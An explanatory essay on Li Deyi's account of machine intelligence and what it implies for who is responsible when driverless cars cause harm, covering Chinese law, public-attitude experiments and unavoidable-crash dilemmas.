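# Li Deyi on AI ethics, responsibility and driverless car dilemmas

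## Li Deyi and his account of machine intelligence

Li Deyi (李德毅) is a Chinese computer scientist, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and a builder of driverless vehicles. He earned a doctorate at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh in 1983, then returned to China to work on artificial intelligence when most people expected little of it. He later became president of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI), the national learned society for the field, and he still publishes, now from the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing. His views on how machines should behave, and on who is responsible for the harm they cause, depend on his account of what a machine is. He has expressed these views in scattered interviews, speeches and papers that are mainly about cognition.

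Li studied uncertainty for a long time. According to the World Robot Conference's profile *LI Deyi*, he devised a model that converts qualitative concepts into quantitative data and back again, for example between the word "near" and a distance in metres. He brought this interest to driverless cars with his "driving brain", which does the driver's thinking and imitates the uncertainty of human driving. In 2012 his team ran a driverless car from Beijing to Tianjin 18 times by motorway and wrote 18 test reports, counting the stops, the turns of the wheel and the presses of the brake. The team also ran a driverless trip from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng.

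Sources disagree about the dates of Li's CAAI presidency. He held the office in late 2016, when an interviewer introduced him as president. By 25 July 2020 it had passed to Dai Qionghai, whom Tsinghua University (2020) named as president in its report on a CAAI conference that opened that day. The author note in *The Four Most Basic Elements In Machine Cognition* by Li, Yin and colleagues (2024) still lists Li as president, but it appears to be out of date. He is now honorary president, according to the CAAI's *ACAIT2026丨第十届亚洲人工智能技术大会征稿通知*, a call for papers for a conference in Chongqing in autumn 2026.

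Engineers usually grade vehicles like Li's by the driving automation levels in the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) standard J3016. The scale runs from L0 (no automation), through stages at which a person must supervise or be ready to take over, to L5 (full automation everywhere). Li and colleagues suspect that the scale has misled people into treating driving as a problem of automatic control, when the hard part is the driver's cognition.

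Philosophers contributed the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone will die whatever an agent does, and the agent must choose who. Lawyers and philosophers distinguish moral responsibility, which means being open to blame for a harm, from legal liability, which means being bound by law to pay compensation or be punished for it. For example, an employer can owe damages for an employee's crash without having done anything blameworthy.

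### Intelligence without consciousness

Li's most compact statement about machines is *新一代人工智能十问* ("Ten questions for new-generation AI"), an undated magazine foreword that lists ten questions for discussion. He begins with definitions that he offers as common ground. He defines intelligence as the ability to learn, and to explain and solve problems. Artificial intelligence, in his definition, is intelligence separated from the living body, an extension of human intelligence outside it. Neither definition mentions feeling. In the fourth question, Li assumes that robots will not have human emotions and desires, and asks whether they will still have any drive to learn.

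Li leaves open the first question, whether consciousness, emotion, wisdom and intelligence contain one another or merely go together. This is awkward because, if intelligence contained consciousness, nobody could separate intelligence from the living body and leave consciousness behind.

In his later papers, Li tries to close the gap with what he calls cognitive physics, a programme of explaining human and machine thinking through matter, energy, structure and time. Li and colleagues introduce these elements historically. A wheel is matter with a structure, a steam engine adds energy, and a cognitive machine (Li's term for one that perceives, remembers, learns and acts without being biologically alive) adds time. They do not count clocks, which are much older, because a clock only displays the time, whereas time contributes to how a computer runs. Li (2026) explains in *智创未来，未来已来* ("Intelligence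 creates the future, and the future is here") that the machine uses energy to produce a clock signal, which puts operations in order. That order supports recursion, which reduces complicated behaviour to simple instructions executed repeatedly.

Li treats matter and energy as physical, and structure and time as abstractions available only to something with a memory. From there, Li divides the contents of any thinking system into "hard-structured ware", which is structure fixed in matter and energy, and "soft-structured ware", which is pattern, such as symbols, concepts and programs. In a driverless car, the chassis, motor, sensors and chips are hard, while the driving program, map and traffic rules are soft. Soft structure always needs a carrier, but it isn't tied to a particular one. In *Interactive Embodied Intelligence of Machines* (2024), Li compares it to sheet music, which can be played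 on a violin, a piano or a drum.

If thinking is soft structure, and soft structure can change carriers, then intelligence can leave the body in which it evolved, much as writing let thoughts outlast the people who had them. Li and colleagues list consciousness, desire, emotion, belief and intelligence as the ingredients of a person's inner world, and they want to transfer only intelligence, "without the entanglement of consciousness and emotions". They associate the standards by which people judge value, including love, equality, justice and human rights, with the other four. The January 2026 essay gives a rough evolutionary account that fits this division, in which Li places consciousness in the brainstem, says emotion appeared with the mammals, and puts the great growth of the cortex on top of both.

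Li's argument makes a fair case that machines can have intelligence in his sense, but a much weaker case that they lack consciousness. A human brain is also matter, energy, structure and time, and it is conscious, so the four elements cannot by themselves explain why a machine made of them would be intelligent but not conscious. The evolutionary story doesn't settle the question either, since a layer that grew on top of another may still depend on it. In the 2024 abstract, Li and colleagues also equate soft-structured ware with mind and count feelings among its levels, next to concepts and knowledge. If feelings are soft structure, and soft structure can change carriers, Li needs a further reason for thinking that feelings cannot be transferred to machines.

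Li excludes feeling from machine intelligence through his definition, which covers only what a system can do. One can measure learning and problem-solving without deciding whether the system feels anything. His proposed test of success, the embodied Turing test, likewise compares only outward behaviour. This approach is reasonable for an engineer, but it means that Li's ethics rests on the assumption that machines do not feel, which his physics has not established.

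Li answers the fourth question, about the drive to learn, more firmly. In the 2024 paper on embodied intelligence, people set the machine's goals. Li describes "guide engineers" who teach a machine its work, and he uses the term "mission alignment" for how the machine comes to understand the objectives of tasks that humans have defined. He also quotes a warning from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that people who start a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they really desire. Elsewhere Li speaks of the "self-driven growth" of machine cognition. Given the passage on mission alignment, this seems to mean that the machine improves by itself at goals people have chosen, rather than that it has wants of its own.

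Li's most recent paper (Li 2026), published in May in *Physics in the 21st Century*, takes the separation further by presenting cognitive physics as freeing intelligence from the "black box" of human consciousness and making it transparent and physically explainable. The claim that it becomes transparent and explainable is hard to accept as it stands. Two years earlier, Li himself had listed the limitations of deep learning and traced them to its "intrinsic inadequate explainability". Knowing that a network runs on energy and clock cycles does not explain why the car it controls braked. Li must mean that the general principle is transparent, but questions about blame usually concern a particular decision.

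### Whether a cognitive machine is alive

One of Li's claims seems to contradict the rest. In 2023 he published a paper on cognitive physics in the journal *Intelligent Computing*. A press account from the journal, published by Neuroscience News as *Machine Intelligence and Humanity Benefit From "Spiral" of Mutual Learning*, reports that he believes "machines can be considered living things". A year later, Li and colleagues wrote that a cognitive machine is not a living entity composed of cells, cannot reproduce and cannot start itself.

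Li is unlikely to have changed his mind, because the 2024 paper is the English version of one that appeared in Chinese in 2023, the same year as the paper behind the press account. The sentence about living things is the press writer's paraphrase, not a quotation from Li.

The press account gives entropy, a physical measure of disorder, as the reason. Entropy never falls in an isolated system. In *What is Life?*, the physicist Erwin Schrödinger asked how organisms nevertheless stay orderly, and answered that they feed on "negative entropy": they take in ordered energy, for instance as food, and pass disorder on to their surroundings. An organism's entropy can fall only if the entropy of its surroundings rises by at least as much. Neuroscience News has this backwards when it says that humans and machines lower the disorder of their environment. The comparison between organisms and machines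 still holds, since a running computer also uses energy to keep itself in an ordered state.

Relying on negative entropy does not show that something is alive, since a refrigerator relies on it too. In the January 2026 essay, Li wrote that the Earth and human societies live on negative entropy just as life does, because the Earth keeps its order through the cycle of the seasons and societies keep theirs through structure and social order. People don't usually consider either one an organism for that reason. The same essay lists artificial life separately, after intelligent machines, among human creations, which would be odd if the machines were already alive.

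The two statements are therefore consistent if "living" has two senses. Anything that maintains its order by drawing on energy is living in the thermodynamic sense, including cognitive machines, but these machines don't meet the biological definition, which requires cells, growth and reproduction. Li and colleagues use both senses within a few pages. They write that humans and machines alike "depend on negative entropy for living", but also that the machine's hardware cannot grow, repair or copy itself, and that only its soft structure can be copied. Even the inability to start is narrower than it sounds, because a machine that has lost power will boot up again once somebody restores it, and it can put itself to sleep and wait for a signal to wake.

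The thermodynamic sense is too minimal to have any moral significance, and Li and his co-authors give it none. Their scheme ties value to consciousness, desire, emotion and belief. A machine that acquired these would raise a real question about how people should treat it, but merely keeping its entropy down would not be enough.

### Living alongside machines

Li's view of the future has changed more than his view of the machine. In the 2016 interview, given when he was 72 and in the year AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, he said people should feel some awe before AI because machines can copy abilities from one another. The child of a master of English still has to memorise the vocabulary from scratch, but once one machine recognises speech with 97% accuracy, every machine in principle can. A Beijing taxi driver would need at least two years to learn Tianjin equally well, while Li thought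 he could swap the memory in a driving brain and have the car ready in perhaps two days. Awe here means taking seriously a technology that improves faster than biology does, and has little to do with reverence or with owing the machine anything.

In the same conversation he speculated that robots might one day become a "robot kind" (机器人类) living in harmony with humanity. He was confident that humans would stay in charge as the robots' creators, managers or users, and compared the relationship to a dance in which humans lead. He was confident partly because, as he saw it then, AI did well only in particular fields that people had to formalise for it, and brain science offered no concrete route to a machine that surpassed humans in every area.

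By 2024 Li no longer wrote about a robot kind. He and his colleagues wrote that AI does not produce artificial life or aim at a human appearance, and that there is no sign of "the world of robots united", a phrase that looks like a joke on the slogan about the workers of the world. This does not strictly contradict the earlier remark, which was about what might happen "perhaps one day" rather than the present, but the emphasis is different. In the 2024 paper they describe machines as a labour force that takes over hard and dangerous work so that people can do more creative things, and machine development as keeping humans at the control centre of production.

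Li has also dropped the limit of 2016. In January 2026 he wrote that machines will come to surpass human intelligence as a matter of course, as they already surpass human strength. In support, he calculated that a machine taking one step every femtosecond would take as many steps in a second as a person taking one step a second would in about 32 million years, though this doesn't measure the quality of the thinking. He now calls the relationship between humans and machines symbiosis, and sums it up by adapting the sociologist Fei Xiaotong's well-known maxim about cultures appreciating their own beauty and each other's, replacing "beauty" with "intelligence". In May he wrote of the "symbiosis, integration and co-growth" of humans and machines, and he didn't use the image of the lead dancer in either text.

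Symbiosis is an odd word for the relationship between people and machines, given Li's other views. Partners in a symbiosis can each gain or lose something, and a machine without desires has nothing at stake. If Li is right about where machines are heading, people also cannot keep leading by being cleverer. In his account, their remaining role is to set purposes, since even a machine that outthinks its human teachers still gets its missions from them.

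## Who is responsible for what an intelligent machine does

*轮式机器人的实践与展望* ("Wheeled robots: practice and prospects"), by Li and Zheng Siyi (2015), appeared in a journal issue devoted to that year's World Robot Conference. It lists ten points on which they thought people working on intelligent cars were coming to agree. According to the sixth, neither the ethical problems that such cars bring nor the changes to traffic rules will much affect who is responsible. The manufacturer will still answer for the quality of the car, and "the person responsible for the vehicle" (车辆责任人) will still answer for accidents on the road.

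Li and Zheng give no argument for this forecast. It is also nearly circular, because they don't explain who the person responsible for the vehicle is. They seem to have had something like a driver in mind, since in their fifth point they compare person and car to rider and horse and insist that the person must be able to intervene. They call this arrangement dual driving and dual control. Alibaba Cloud's *Thinking of unmanned vehicle technology*, a rough translation of a talk Li gave at a Baidu seminar, adds that the automatic system should keep working quietly while the person drives, which avoids an abrupt switch between the two.

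It is fair to hold a rider responsible for a horse while the rider has the reins. But Li and Zheng also hope for a car that would take a driver who suddenly falls ill straight to hospital, as a horse carries its injured rider home. That driver can't supervise anything, and the 2015 formula doesn't settle who would be responsible for a crash on the way. The formula also doesn't fit a vehicle with nobody at the wheel, and Li and Zheng expected more than 80% of vehicles on the road to drive themselves by about 2025.

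In their 2024 paper on machine cognition, Li and colleagues do not say who is responsible for what an intelligent machine does. They call driving accidents "ubiquitous" and treat them as a reason to build more intelligent vehicles, but do not discuss who should compensate the people hurt.

### The argument from lack of consciousness

Li's writings contain about half of an argument that people must answer for what machines do. The reader has to supply the rest:

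1. Machines have no consciousness, emotions or desires. Li partly states and partly assumes this.
2. People create, manage and use machines. Li states this in Zhejiang Online's *未来的15年到20年,将是人工智能的时代* (2016) ("The next 15 to 20 years will be the age of AI"), the interview in which he cast humans as the lead dancers.
3. Something without consciousness or desires cannot be responsible. This is an inference.
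4. The people who created, managed or used the machine are therefore responsible for the harm it does. This is also an inference, though the 2015 forecast points the same way.

If Li is right that machines feel nothing, whether a machine can be responsible depends on the kind of responsibility. It seems pointless to blame something that cannot regret anything or fear a penalty. Partly for this reason, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) left the car itself off the list of parties people could hold responsible in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, their study of public attitudes to driverless car crashes.

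Lack of consciousness is a much more convincing reason to exempt machines from blame than from legal liability, since companies aren't conscious and can still be liable. A court can order a company to pay because the law lets the company own property and be sued in its own name. A legislature could in principle do the same for a driverless bus by giving it an insurance fund and letting injured people claim against it. That might be a bad idea, since the money would still come from people and the maker could use the arrangement to cap its own losses. But those objections are about incentives, and they would apply equally to a conscious bus.

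Li and Zheng open the 2015 article by reserving the name robot for a machine that interacts with you as a friend and becomes your partner, rather than one that is only your tool. Calling a machine a partner could suggest that it shares the blame, as people usually expect partners to, but the article doesn't discuss this. Li and Zheng do list a robot that arbitrates traffic accidents among the machines worth developing, so they could imagine a machine deciding who was at fault, but they left fault itself with people. Cheng and Zhang (2025), in *The Mechanism of Responsibility Generation and the Logic of Ethical Governance*, reach a compatible view through philosophy, rejecting models that treat a machine's capacity to act as moral personhood.

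The second premise is true, but it doesn't establish which person is responsible. Creators, managers and users are usually different people with different amounts of control. In the 2016 interview, Li described a farmer running a hundred driverless tractors from a dispatch room and checking which ones had gone wrong. That farmer manages every tractor but can hardly watch each one as closely as a driver would. China's 2021 ethical norms for AI also hold that people are responsible, but that principle leaves open how to divide responsibility among them.

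### Machines that go on learning

Another weakness of the inference to human responsibility is that perhaps nobody is to blame. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a learning machine does harm and no person had enough control or foresight to be fairly blamed. Zhai, Wang and Liu trace these two conditions to Aristotle, who held that responsible agents must control what they do and know what they are doing.

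Li's machines make both conditions harder to meet. After a human driver has taught it, the driving brain keeps learning by itself through "self-driven growth" and stores the results in long-term memory. After a year on the road, it may act on experience that its maker has never examined. Copying adds to the problem because a bad habit would spread from machine to machine as easily as a skill.

A maker could still foresee harm in general without foreseeing a particular crash. Li and Zheng supply the evidence for this themselves, since their first point is that wheeled robots will never stop making mistakes, even with a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰. They put the failure rate of an experienced professional driver at about one drive in 1,000. They then suppose that satellite, camera and radar navigation each fail once in 100 times, and multiply:

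10⁻² × 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶

The calculation holds only if the three systems fail independently and the car can drive using any one of them alone. Heavy rain can degrade cameras and radar together, which would break the first condition. Even if the figure were right, a fleet making a million trips a day would average one failure a day. Its maker couldn't predict which trips would fail but would know to expect failures, which is enough to create duties to test, monitor and insure.

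Li also relies on teaching. In the 2024 paper, machines perform "value alignment in interactions with people who teach them", and a driving brain that does badly can go back to an earlier stage of instruction. Li prefers the term "guided" learning because the usual Chinese term for supervised learning suggests only oversight and leaves out explanation and the correction of errors. On this view, a machine's growth is more like an apprenticeship than a drift away from human control, and its teachers can notice and correct what it has picked up.

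This is the best reply Li's work offers to the gap, but it is only a sketch. He and his colleagues do not say how to measure whether alignment has succeeded. They tie values to inner states that their machines lack, so "value alignment" can only mean that the machine behaves as its teachers would wish. A machine that satisfies its teacher in familiar traffic may fail in a situation that neither has met, and alignment does not help if the teacher drives badly.

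Luo and Mei, in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Function Without High-Order Moral Algorithms?*, give an answer that doesn't require the machine to learn well. They argue that the more intelligent a vehicle becomes, the earlier the risk of an accident has to be assigned to someone, so responsibility is settled before the vehicle sets off. They deny that this burdens the algorithm's supplier with "original sin". Applied to Li's machines, their argument would trace responsibility to the decision to release a car that keeps learning, or to let it act on new memories without testing them. A firm controls that decision even if it can't control what the car does a year later.

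There are still cases where no one is to blame. A company might test carefully, correct every fault it finds and still injure someone through a failure that no reasonable test would have caught. It would be wrong to invent a culprit then, but the law can specify in advance who pays compensation.

### A bus injures a pedestrian

Li told Zhejiang Online that he was working with Yutong, a bus maker in Zhengzhou, on a driverless bus that carried staff around the company's factory site. In a hypothetical case, a similar bus is driving on a city street with nobody in the driver's seat. Its driving brain has learned to imitate a skilled human, called the benchmark driver. A pedestrian steps out near a stop, the bus brakes late, and the pedestrian breaks a leg. Investigators find that the benchmark driver habitually passed that stop a little too fast, and that the bus had learned to do the same.

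Responsibility depends first on the pedestrian's own conduct. In 2024 an Apollo Go robotaxi in Wuhan went through a green light and lightly struck a pedestrian crossing against the red. The lawyer Daniel Wang said in iChongqing's *Can Laws Keep Pace with Autonomous Vehicles?* (2024) that liability in that case depends on several factors. Suppose the pedestrian in the bus example was crossing lawfully.

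The benchmark driver caused the habit but had no control over the bus that day. Blaming the driver would be fair only if the driver was reckless during the lessons or hid something the developer needed to know. Driving instructors aren't normally responsible for their former pupils' crashes, and this driver probably didn't choose which parts of the driving the machine would keep.

The developer is in a much weaker position. It chose the teacher, selected the data and decided when the bus was ready, and anyone who trains a machine by imitation can foresee that it will copy faults along with skills. Passing Li's embodied Turing test would not excuse the developer either, because a bus that observers couldn't tell from its teacher would brake late wherever the teacher did. Huanqiu's commentary *从无人车临时停滞说起* ("On the brief stalling of driverless cars"), which followed a stoppage of robotaxis in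 Wuhan, denies that driverless cars are meant to imitate experienced drivers. It argues for a higher duty of care than human drivers bear, on the ground that machines don't tire or lose concentration. By that standard, the developer is at fault even if most good drivers would have passed the stop at the same speed.

Li and Zheng's formula makes the manufacturer responsible for the quality of the vehicle. That works well for a faulty brake but less well for a fault in how the vehicle drives, because the firm that builds the bus may not have built its driving brain. Li and his colleagues recall that a well-known bus company made the chassis for their road trials, and that it has since given up autonomous driving and outsourced the work. If the brakes and sensors met their specifications, the bus maker has a good case for passing the claim to the developer.

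"The person responsible for the vehicle" most naturally means the operator, which picks the route, maintains the bus, installs the updates and earns the fares. The operator would deserve blame if it had ignored earlier reports of hard braking at the stop. Without such reports it may have done nothing wrong, but it still makes sense for the operator to pay first, since it can insure the fleet and recover the money from whoever was at fault.

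The passenger only chose a destination, so they are not responsible for what the bus does unless they interfered with it. Legal scholars have mostly taken the same view of the occupants of fully driverless vehicles, and Vladeck compared these occupants to potted plants.

### Why people blame the passenger anyway

The public is less forgiving than the scholars. Zhai, Wang and Liu ran seven online experiments, six in China and one in South Korea, with 2,668 adults. Each participant read about a vehicle that injured a pedestrian who had suddenly crossed the road. The occupant, who could not control the vehicle, was either the owner of a fully driverless private car or a passenger in a driverless or ordinary taxi. In the private car, for instance, the owner was looking at a phone when the system failed.

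In most of the experiments, participants divided ten points of responsibility between the occupant and another party: the manufacturer for the private car, the manufacturer and service operator for the driverless taxi, and the driver for the ordinary taxi. They divided the points separately for causation, blame and legal liability, and the researchers averaged the three. The researchers then pooled five comparable experiments. Compared with ordinary taxi passengers, car owners received 1.07 standard deviations more responsibility and driverless taxi passengers received 0.67 more. Participants still gave occupants only a secondary share.

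The result held when participants rated the occupant on a scale instead of dividing points, and when they imagined themselves in the vehicle, which might have made them more lenient. It weakened when the occupant was still waiting to be picked up. Participants still assigned extra responsibility to the owner of a private car, but the responsibility they assigned to passengers waiting for the two kinds of taxi no longer differed significantly.

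Ownership can't explain why people blame someone who has merely hailed a driverless taxi. Mistaken beliefs about control don't explain it either, because participants in both countries thought the three occupants had about equal control. In the last experiment, the researchers asked whether the occupant should have expected such an accident and its consequences. Participants expected more foresight of people who used driverless vehicles, and this accounted for part of the difference in how much responsibility they assigned.

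That explanation is plausible but uncertain. The researchers measured beliefs about foresight without varying them, so participants may have blamed the occupant first and justified the blame afterwards. The stories also differ in who else could be blamed, a human driver in one and companies in the others, and the researchers accept that such differences in wording may have affected the answers. They add that short invented stories lack the detail of real crashes, that two Asian countries may not represent the rest of the world, and that distrust of the technology could play a part. The experiments show how people assign responsibility, not who deserves it, and Zhai and colleagues say the judgements should not pass directly into law.

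The passenger on the imagined bus could still face hostility. The researchers warn that users may become a "moral crumple zone", taking blame that would otherwise fall on the manufacturer or operator.

### Chinese law on driverless crashes

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The system had misclassified the victim and braked late, and the test driver noticed the danger only about a second before impact. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. The decision drew attention in China, where the law professor Jin Zegang discussed it in an interview that became China Daily's *There can be no passing of the buck to AI* (2019).

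Chinese criminal lawyers disagree about whether existing offences can apply to producers. Pi Yong, in *论自动驾驶汽车生产者的刑事责任* ("On the criminal liability of producers of self-driving cars"), treats the car as a product that cannot commit a crime, and finds that existing offences fit its producers and users badly. A person in the driver's seat who fails to take over, or who takes over too late to change the outcome, would commit no traffic offence unless the law specifically said so. Pi proposes a new scheme in which producers have safety duties both while making the car and while people are using it. In serious circumstances, a producer that refused to carry out the duties that apply during use would face punishment.

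Wei Chao (2024), in *自动驾驶汽车交通肇事的刑法归责* ("Criminal attribution for traffic offences by self-driving cars"), thinks negligence already covers manufacturers whose design is defective. Wei argues that a negligent person need not have foreseen the exact chain of events, so a manufacturer that breached its duty of care can't escape liability on the grounds that nobody understands how the algorithm works. In Wei's view, users may rely on the car to obey traffic law and bear no criminal liability. Zhai's participants thought nearly the opposite, since they expected users to show foresight.

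Wei is right that opacity shouldn't be an excuse, particularly for a firm that chose an opaque design. But every manufacturer can foresee some accidents, so foresight alone can't distinguish criminals from careful engineers. That distinction has to depend on whether the manufacturer breached its duty, which requires a standard for how much testing and correction is enough. Pi's scheme suits Li's machines better because it keeps the producer under a duty while the car continues to learn.

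The rules on compensation are more concrete. According to Zhai and colleagues, Shenzhen's regulations, which took effect in 2022, make a person in the driver's seat pay for the harm even if the car was driving itself. If nobody was in that seat, the owner or user pays. Whoever pays may then recover the money from the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the crash. "User" presumably means whoever runs the vehicle, since it would make little sense to charge a bus passenger. Britain's 2018 act on automated vehicles instead makes the insurer pay.

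Caixin reporters Zhai and Ding (2025) described in *In Depth* how a fatal crash in China in 2025 put policymakers under pressure to clarify who is accountable when driving systems fail. In December 2025, the industry ministry approved the country's first L3 cars, which drive themselves under set conditions but can ask a person to take over. Han Dong (2026), in *让自动驾驶更"有条件"* ("Making automated driving more 'conditional'"), reported that an L3 car in Shenzhen asked its driver to take over and he steered clear of danger. The authorities used the 2022 regulations to settle responsibility quickly. At China's annual political meetings in March 2026, however, delegates and experts were still calling for better law, and Ao Li of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology said that the existing road-safety system could not fully meet the industry's needs.

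Li and Zheng forecast in 2015 that the person in charge of the vehicle would be responsible for accidents and the manufacturer for defects, and Shenzhen divides responsibility similarly. In the bus example, the operator would pay the pedestrian and then try to recover the money. To recover it, the operator would have to show that driving slightly too fast past a bus stop, a habit the machine had learned from a good human driver, counts as a defect.

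## What a driverless car should do when a crash cannot be avoided

### Driving as a problem of cognition

Li thinks much of the car industry has been working on the wrong problem. Engineers are already very good at automatic control, or holding a vehicle to a chosen path and speed. According to Li and colleagues, driverless cars lack the thinking a driver does between seeing and steering. Even after millions of kilometres of practice, they fail to give way to pedestrians, hesitate over changing lanes, ignore the needs of surrounding vehicles and don't stop for someone who flags them down like a taxi.

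They suspect that the L0 to L5 scale encourages the mistake, though they don't explain how. They probably mean that the scale grades a car by how much of the driving it takes over, so a car can reach a high level and still drive badly. An empty shuttle that moves slowly around a fixed route and stops whenever anyone comes near could count as L4. The complaint is slightly unfair, because the scale exists to divide the work between person and system, and anyone settling liability needs that division.

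Li and colleagues are just as impatient with the usual remedies. Some carmakers add dozens of cameras and seven or eight laser scanners, some rely on roadside transmitters and high-precision maps, and others use end-to-end learning, in which a single neural network turns sensor readings directly into steering and braking. Li and colleagues sum up the results by repeating a joke, "We can hear footsteps on the stairs, but no one comes down."

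Zhao, Cui and Liu (2026) report that L4 taxis and delivery vehicles are now in regular trial service in China, and that leading firms are starting to make money on individual vehicles in some places. The field has also moved towards Li's diagnosis. Zhang Jian and colleagues (2026), in *自动驾驶发展现状及趋势* ("The state and trends of autonomous driving"), see it shifting from hand-written rules to world models, which predict how a scene will develop, and entering an age of "cognitive intelligence". But they credit this partly to end-to-end models, which Li distrusted.

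### Learning from a benchmark driver

Li modelled the driving brain on human memory. In *脑认知的形式化* ("Formalising brain cognition"), Li (2015) described a system in which sensors fill a brief sensory memory, and a working memory analyses the situation and decides what to do. The working memory uses a map drawn from the driver's point of view, while long-term memory holds road maps and the vehicle's own characteristics. Li suggested that the brain may have only one way of computing, comparing what it perceives with what it remembers to find similarities. Li and Zheng also thought memory more important than calculation, because the same driver does far better on a familiar road than on an unfamiliar one.

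The 2024 paper sets out three stages of training:

1. The benchmark driver drives while the driving brain learns. The lessons include planning, explanation and interaction as well as demonstration.
2. The driving brain drives, and the benchmark driver intervenes if necessary.
3. The driving brain drives alone, keeps learning and moves its lessons into long-term memory.

Engineers can also plug in memory sticks that hold reference libraries on parking, accident prevention and how to respond to particular situations.

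Li and colleagues consider training successful when the car passes the embodied Turing test, meaning that an observer cannot tell whether the benchmark driver or the machine is driving. Li Zhaoning, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards human-compatible autonomous car*, had 69 participants judge the ride from the passenger's seat in a version of this test on real roads. Ku Yixuan (2025), a member of that team, reports in *迈向人机共生的人工智能* ("Towards AI for human–machine symbiosis") that an L4 vehicle failed it.

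Passing the test would still reveal little about how a car handles emergencies, because observers hardly ever see one. Li and Zheng put a professional driver's failure rate at one in 1,000 drives. At that rate, someone who rode along 50 times would have a 95% chance of seeing no failure, and most failures would be far milder than a choice between two lives.

The test also conflicts with another of Li's aims. He and his colleagues want machines to drive more safely, comfortably and economically than people, but a car that did so noticeably would be recognizable as a machine. They could avoid this conflict by choosing an exceptionally good benchmark driver, or by using the test only for ordinary traffic and setting a separate standard for safety, but the 2024 paper does neither.

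### The road trials and the argument from attention

Li's confidence comes partly from the 18 trial runs from Beijing to Tianjin in 2012 and the trial run from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng. He was proud that the car made the Tianjin runs without the 64-beam American laser scanner then common on driverless cars.

Li and Zheng describe a testing method that grew out of 15 years of such work. An outside party first checks that the converted car still handles properly and that a person can still drive it. Engineers then test the control, radar and camera modules one at a time on a closed site. Next, they test the sensors in pairs, such as radar with satellite positioning, on open roads with light traffic, and finally they test the whole system in typical traffic. This order lets engineers trace a fault to the part that caused it.

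The trials were an achievement for their time, but they offer almost no evidence about unavoidable crashes. The Tianjin runs took place on a motorway, where there should be no children or cyclists. There were also only 18 runs, and even if all of them had been faultless, that would be statistically compatible with a failure rate of about 15% per trip.

Li also argues that driverless cars are safer because a machine's attention never lapses. People get tired or upset, whereas the driverless vehicle of the future, he and his colleagues write, "can always correctly analyze a situation and take the best action". The point about attention is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because a car can misidentify an object even when its attention hasn't lapsed.

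Crash data fit the narrower claim. Chen and Liu (2025), in *Innovation and Balance of Legal Regulation and Ethical Governance in Autonomous Driving*, cite a 2024 comparison by Abdel-Aty and Ding, in which automated vehicles had 50% fewer rear-end collisions and 20% fewer side scrapes than human drivers. Steady attention ought to prevent such crashes. But the automated vehicles' accident rate was 5.25 times the human rate at dawn or dusk, and 1.98 times when turning. Newer cars may do better, but an attentive machine can still be worse than a person at making sense of a difficult scene.

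### A child runs out beside a cyclist

Li does not appear to have published any view on the trolley problem, or on whom a car should protect. His closest statement was the 2015 forecast that ethical problems would hardly change who is responsible for accidents, which concerns what happens after a crash. The 2024 paper promises the "best action" without specifying for whom it should be best.

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 50 km/h along a city street when a child runs out from between parked cars 20 metres ahead. A cyclist is riding beside the car. The car can brake in its lane and perhaps hit the child, or swerve and probably hit the cyclist.

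Li never says what the car should do, but his method seems to imply that it should do whatever the benchmark driver would do. That driver would probably brake hard and stay in the lane, since instructors generally teach people to brake before they steer. Nobody would write a rule about whose life comes first, and the car would learn any such preference from its teacher, just as it learns how to take corners.

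But good drivers react differently. One brakes in a straight line, and another, just as skilled, jerks the wheel away from the child before noticing the cyclist. A developer who chooses which driver the car learns from is therefore choosing who gets hurt, even if the developer compared only the drivers' smoothness and accident records. Learning from many drivers would remove the quirks of any one. In *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Wang and Shum (2026) propose a similar approach, a "driver foundation model" trained on a large dataset and used to compare automated cars with experienced humans. In an emergency, however, the average of two sensible responses can be worse than either, because a car that learned to brake half as hard and swerve half as far might hit both people.

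The benchmark driver also probably never faced this situation during the lessons. If the driving brain works by similarity, as Li suggested, it will retrieve the most similar situation in its memory, which may be one where its teacher rightly steered round a dog or a cardboard box. An accident-prevention library could fill the gap, but somebody would have to decide what the entry for a child and a cyclist should contain, and the car would then be following that decision rather than imitating a driver.

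Even a car that perfectly copied the driver's response would be copying a reflex. People forgive a driver who swerves into a cyclist, because the driver had no time to think, but the developer had months and does not have that excuse. Luo and Mei make a similar argument about the law. A driver who wrenches the wheel to escape an out-of-control car and hits a pedestrian can usually plead necessity, but a programmer who decides in advance to put passengers first cannot, because the programmer faces no immediate danger. A learned habit is less deliberate than a written rule, but a developer who has seen in a simulator what the car does in such a case and releases it unchanged has also made a decision.

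Matching a human is also too low a standard for a machine that reacts faster. Li and colleagues put machine thinking seven or eight orders of magnitude ahead of human thinking. Brakes don't get any stronger as a result, but the delay before they engage can shrink. At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres per second. Assume that a human driver takes one second to react, that the machine takes a tenth of a second, and that either can then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second:

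Machine: 1.4 m + 13.9² ÷ (2 × 7) m ≈ 15 m

H: 13.9 m + 13.9² ÷ (2 × 7) m ≈ 28 m

The driverless car stops five metres short of the child, while the human driver hits the child at about 37 km/h. If the driving brain had copied its human teacher's timing as well as judgement, it would have turned an avoidable crash into a dilemma. Li surely wouldn't want that, but copying human timing would help the car pass the embodied Turing test.

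### Whether the car needs a moral algorithm

Chinese philosophers have debated whether a driverless car should have a moral algorithm, a rule that decides whose safety comes first when the car cannot avoid a collision. Li Deyi leaves this question out. Li Dashan (2023), in *自动驾驶无需高阶道德算法* ("Autonomous driving needs no higher-order moral algorithm"), argues that a car should not have one. He distinguishes these higher-order algorithms from first-order algorithms, which make a car stop at red lights, give way to pedestrians and let ambulances through. First-order algorithms make the car an expert driver, and he judges them by safety, efficiency and comfort. A higher-order algorithm, based for example on utilitarianism, would make the car a moral chooser, which he considers neither necessary nor feasible.

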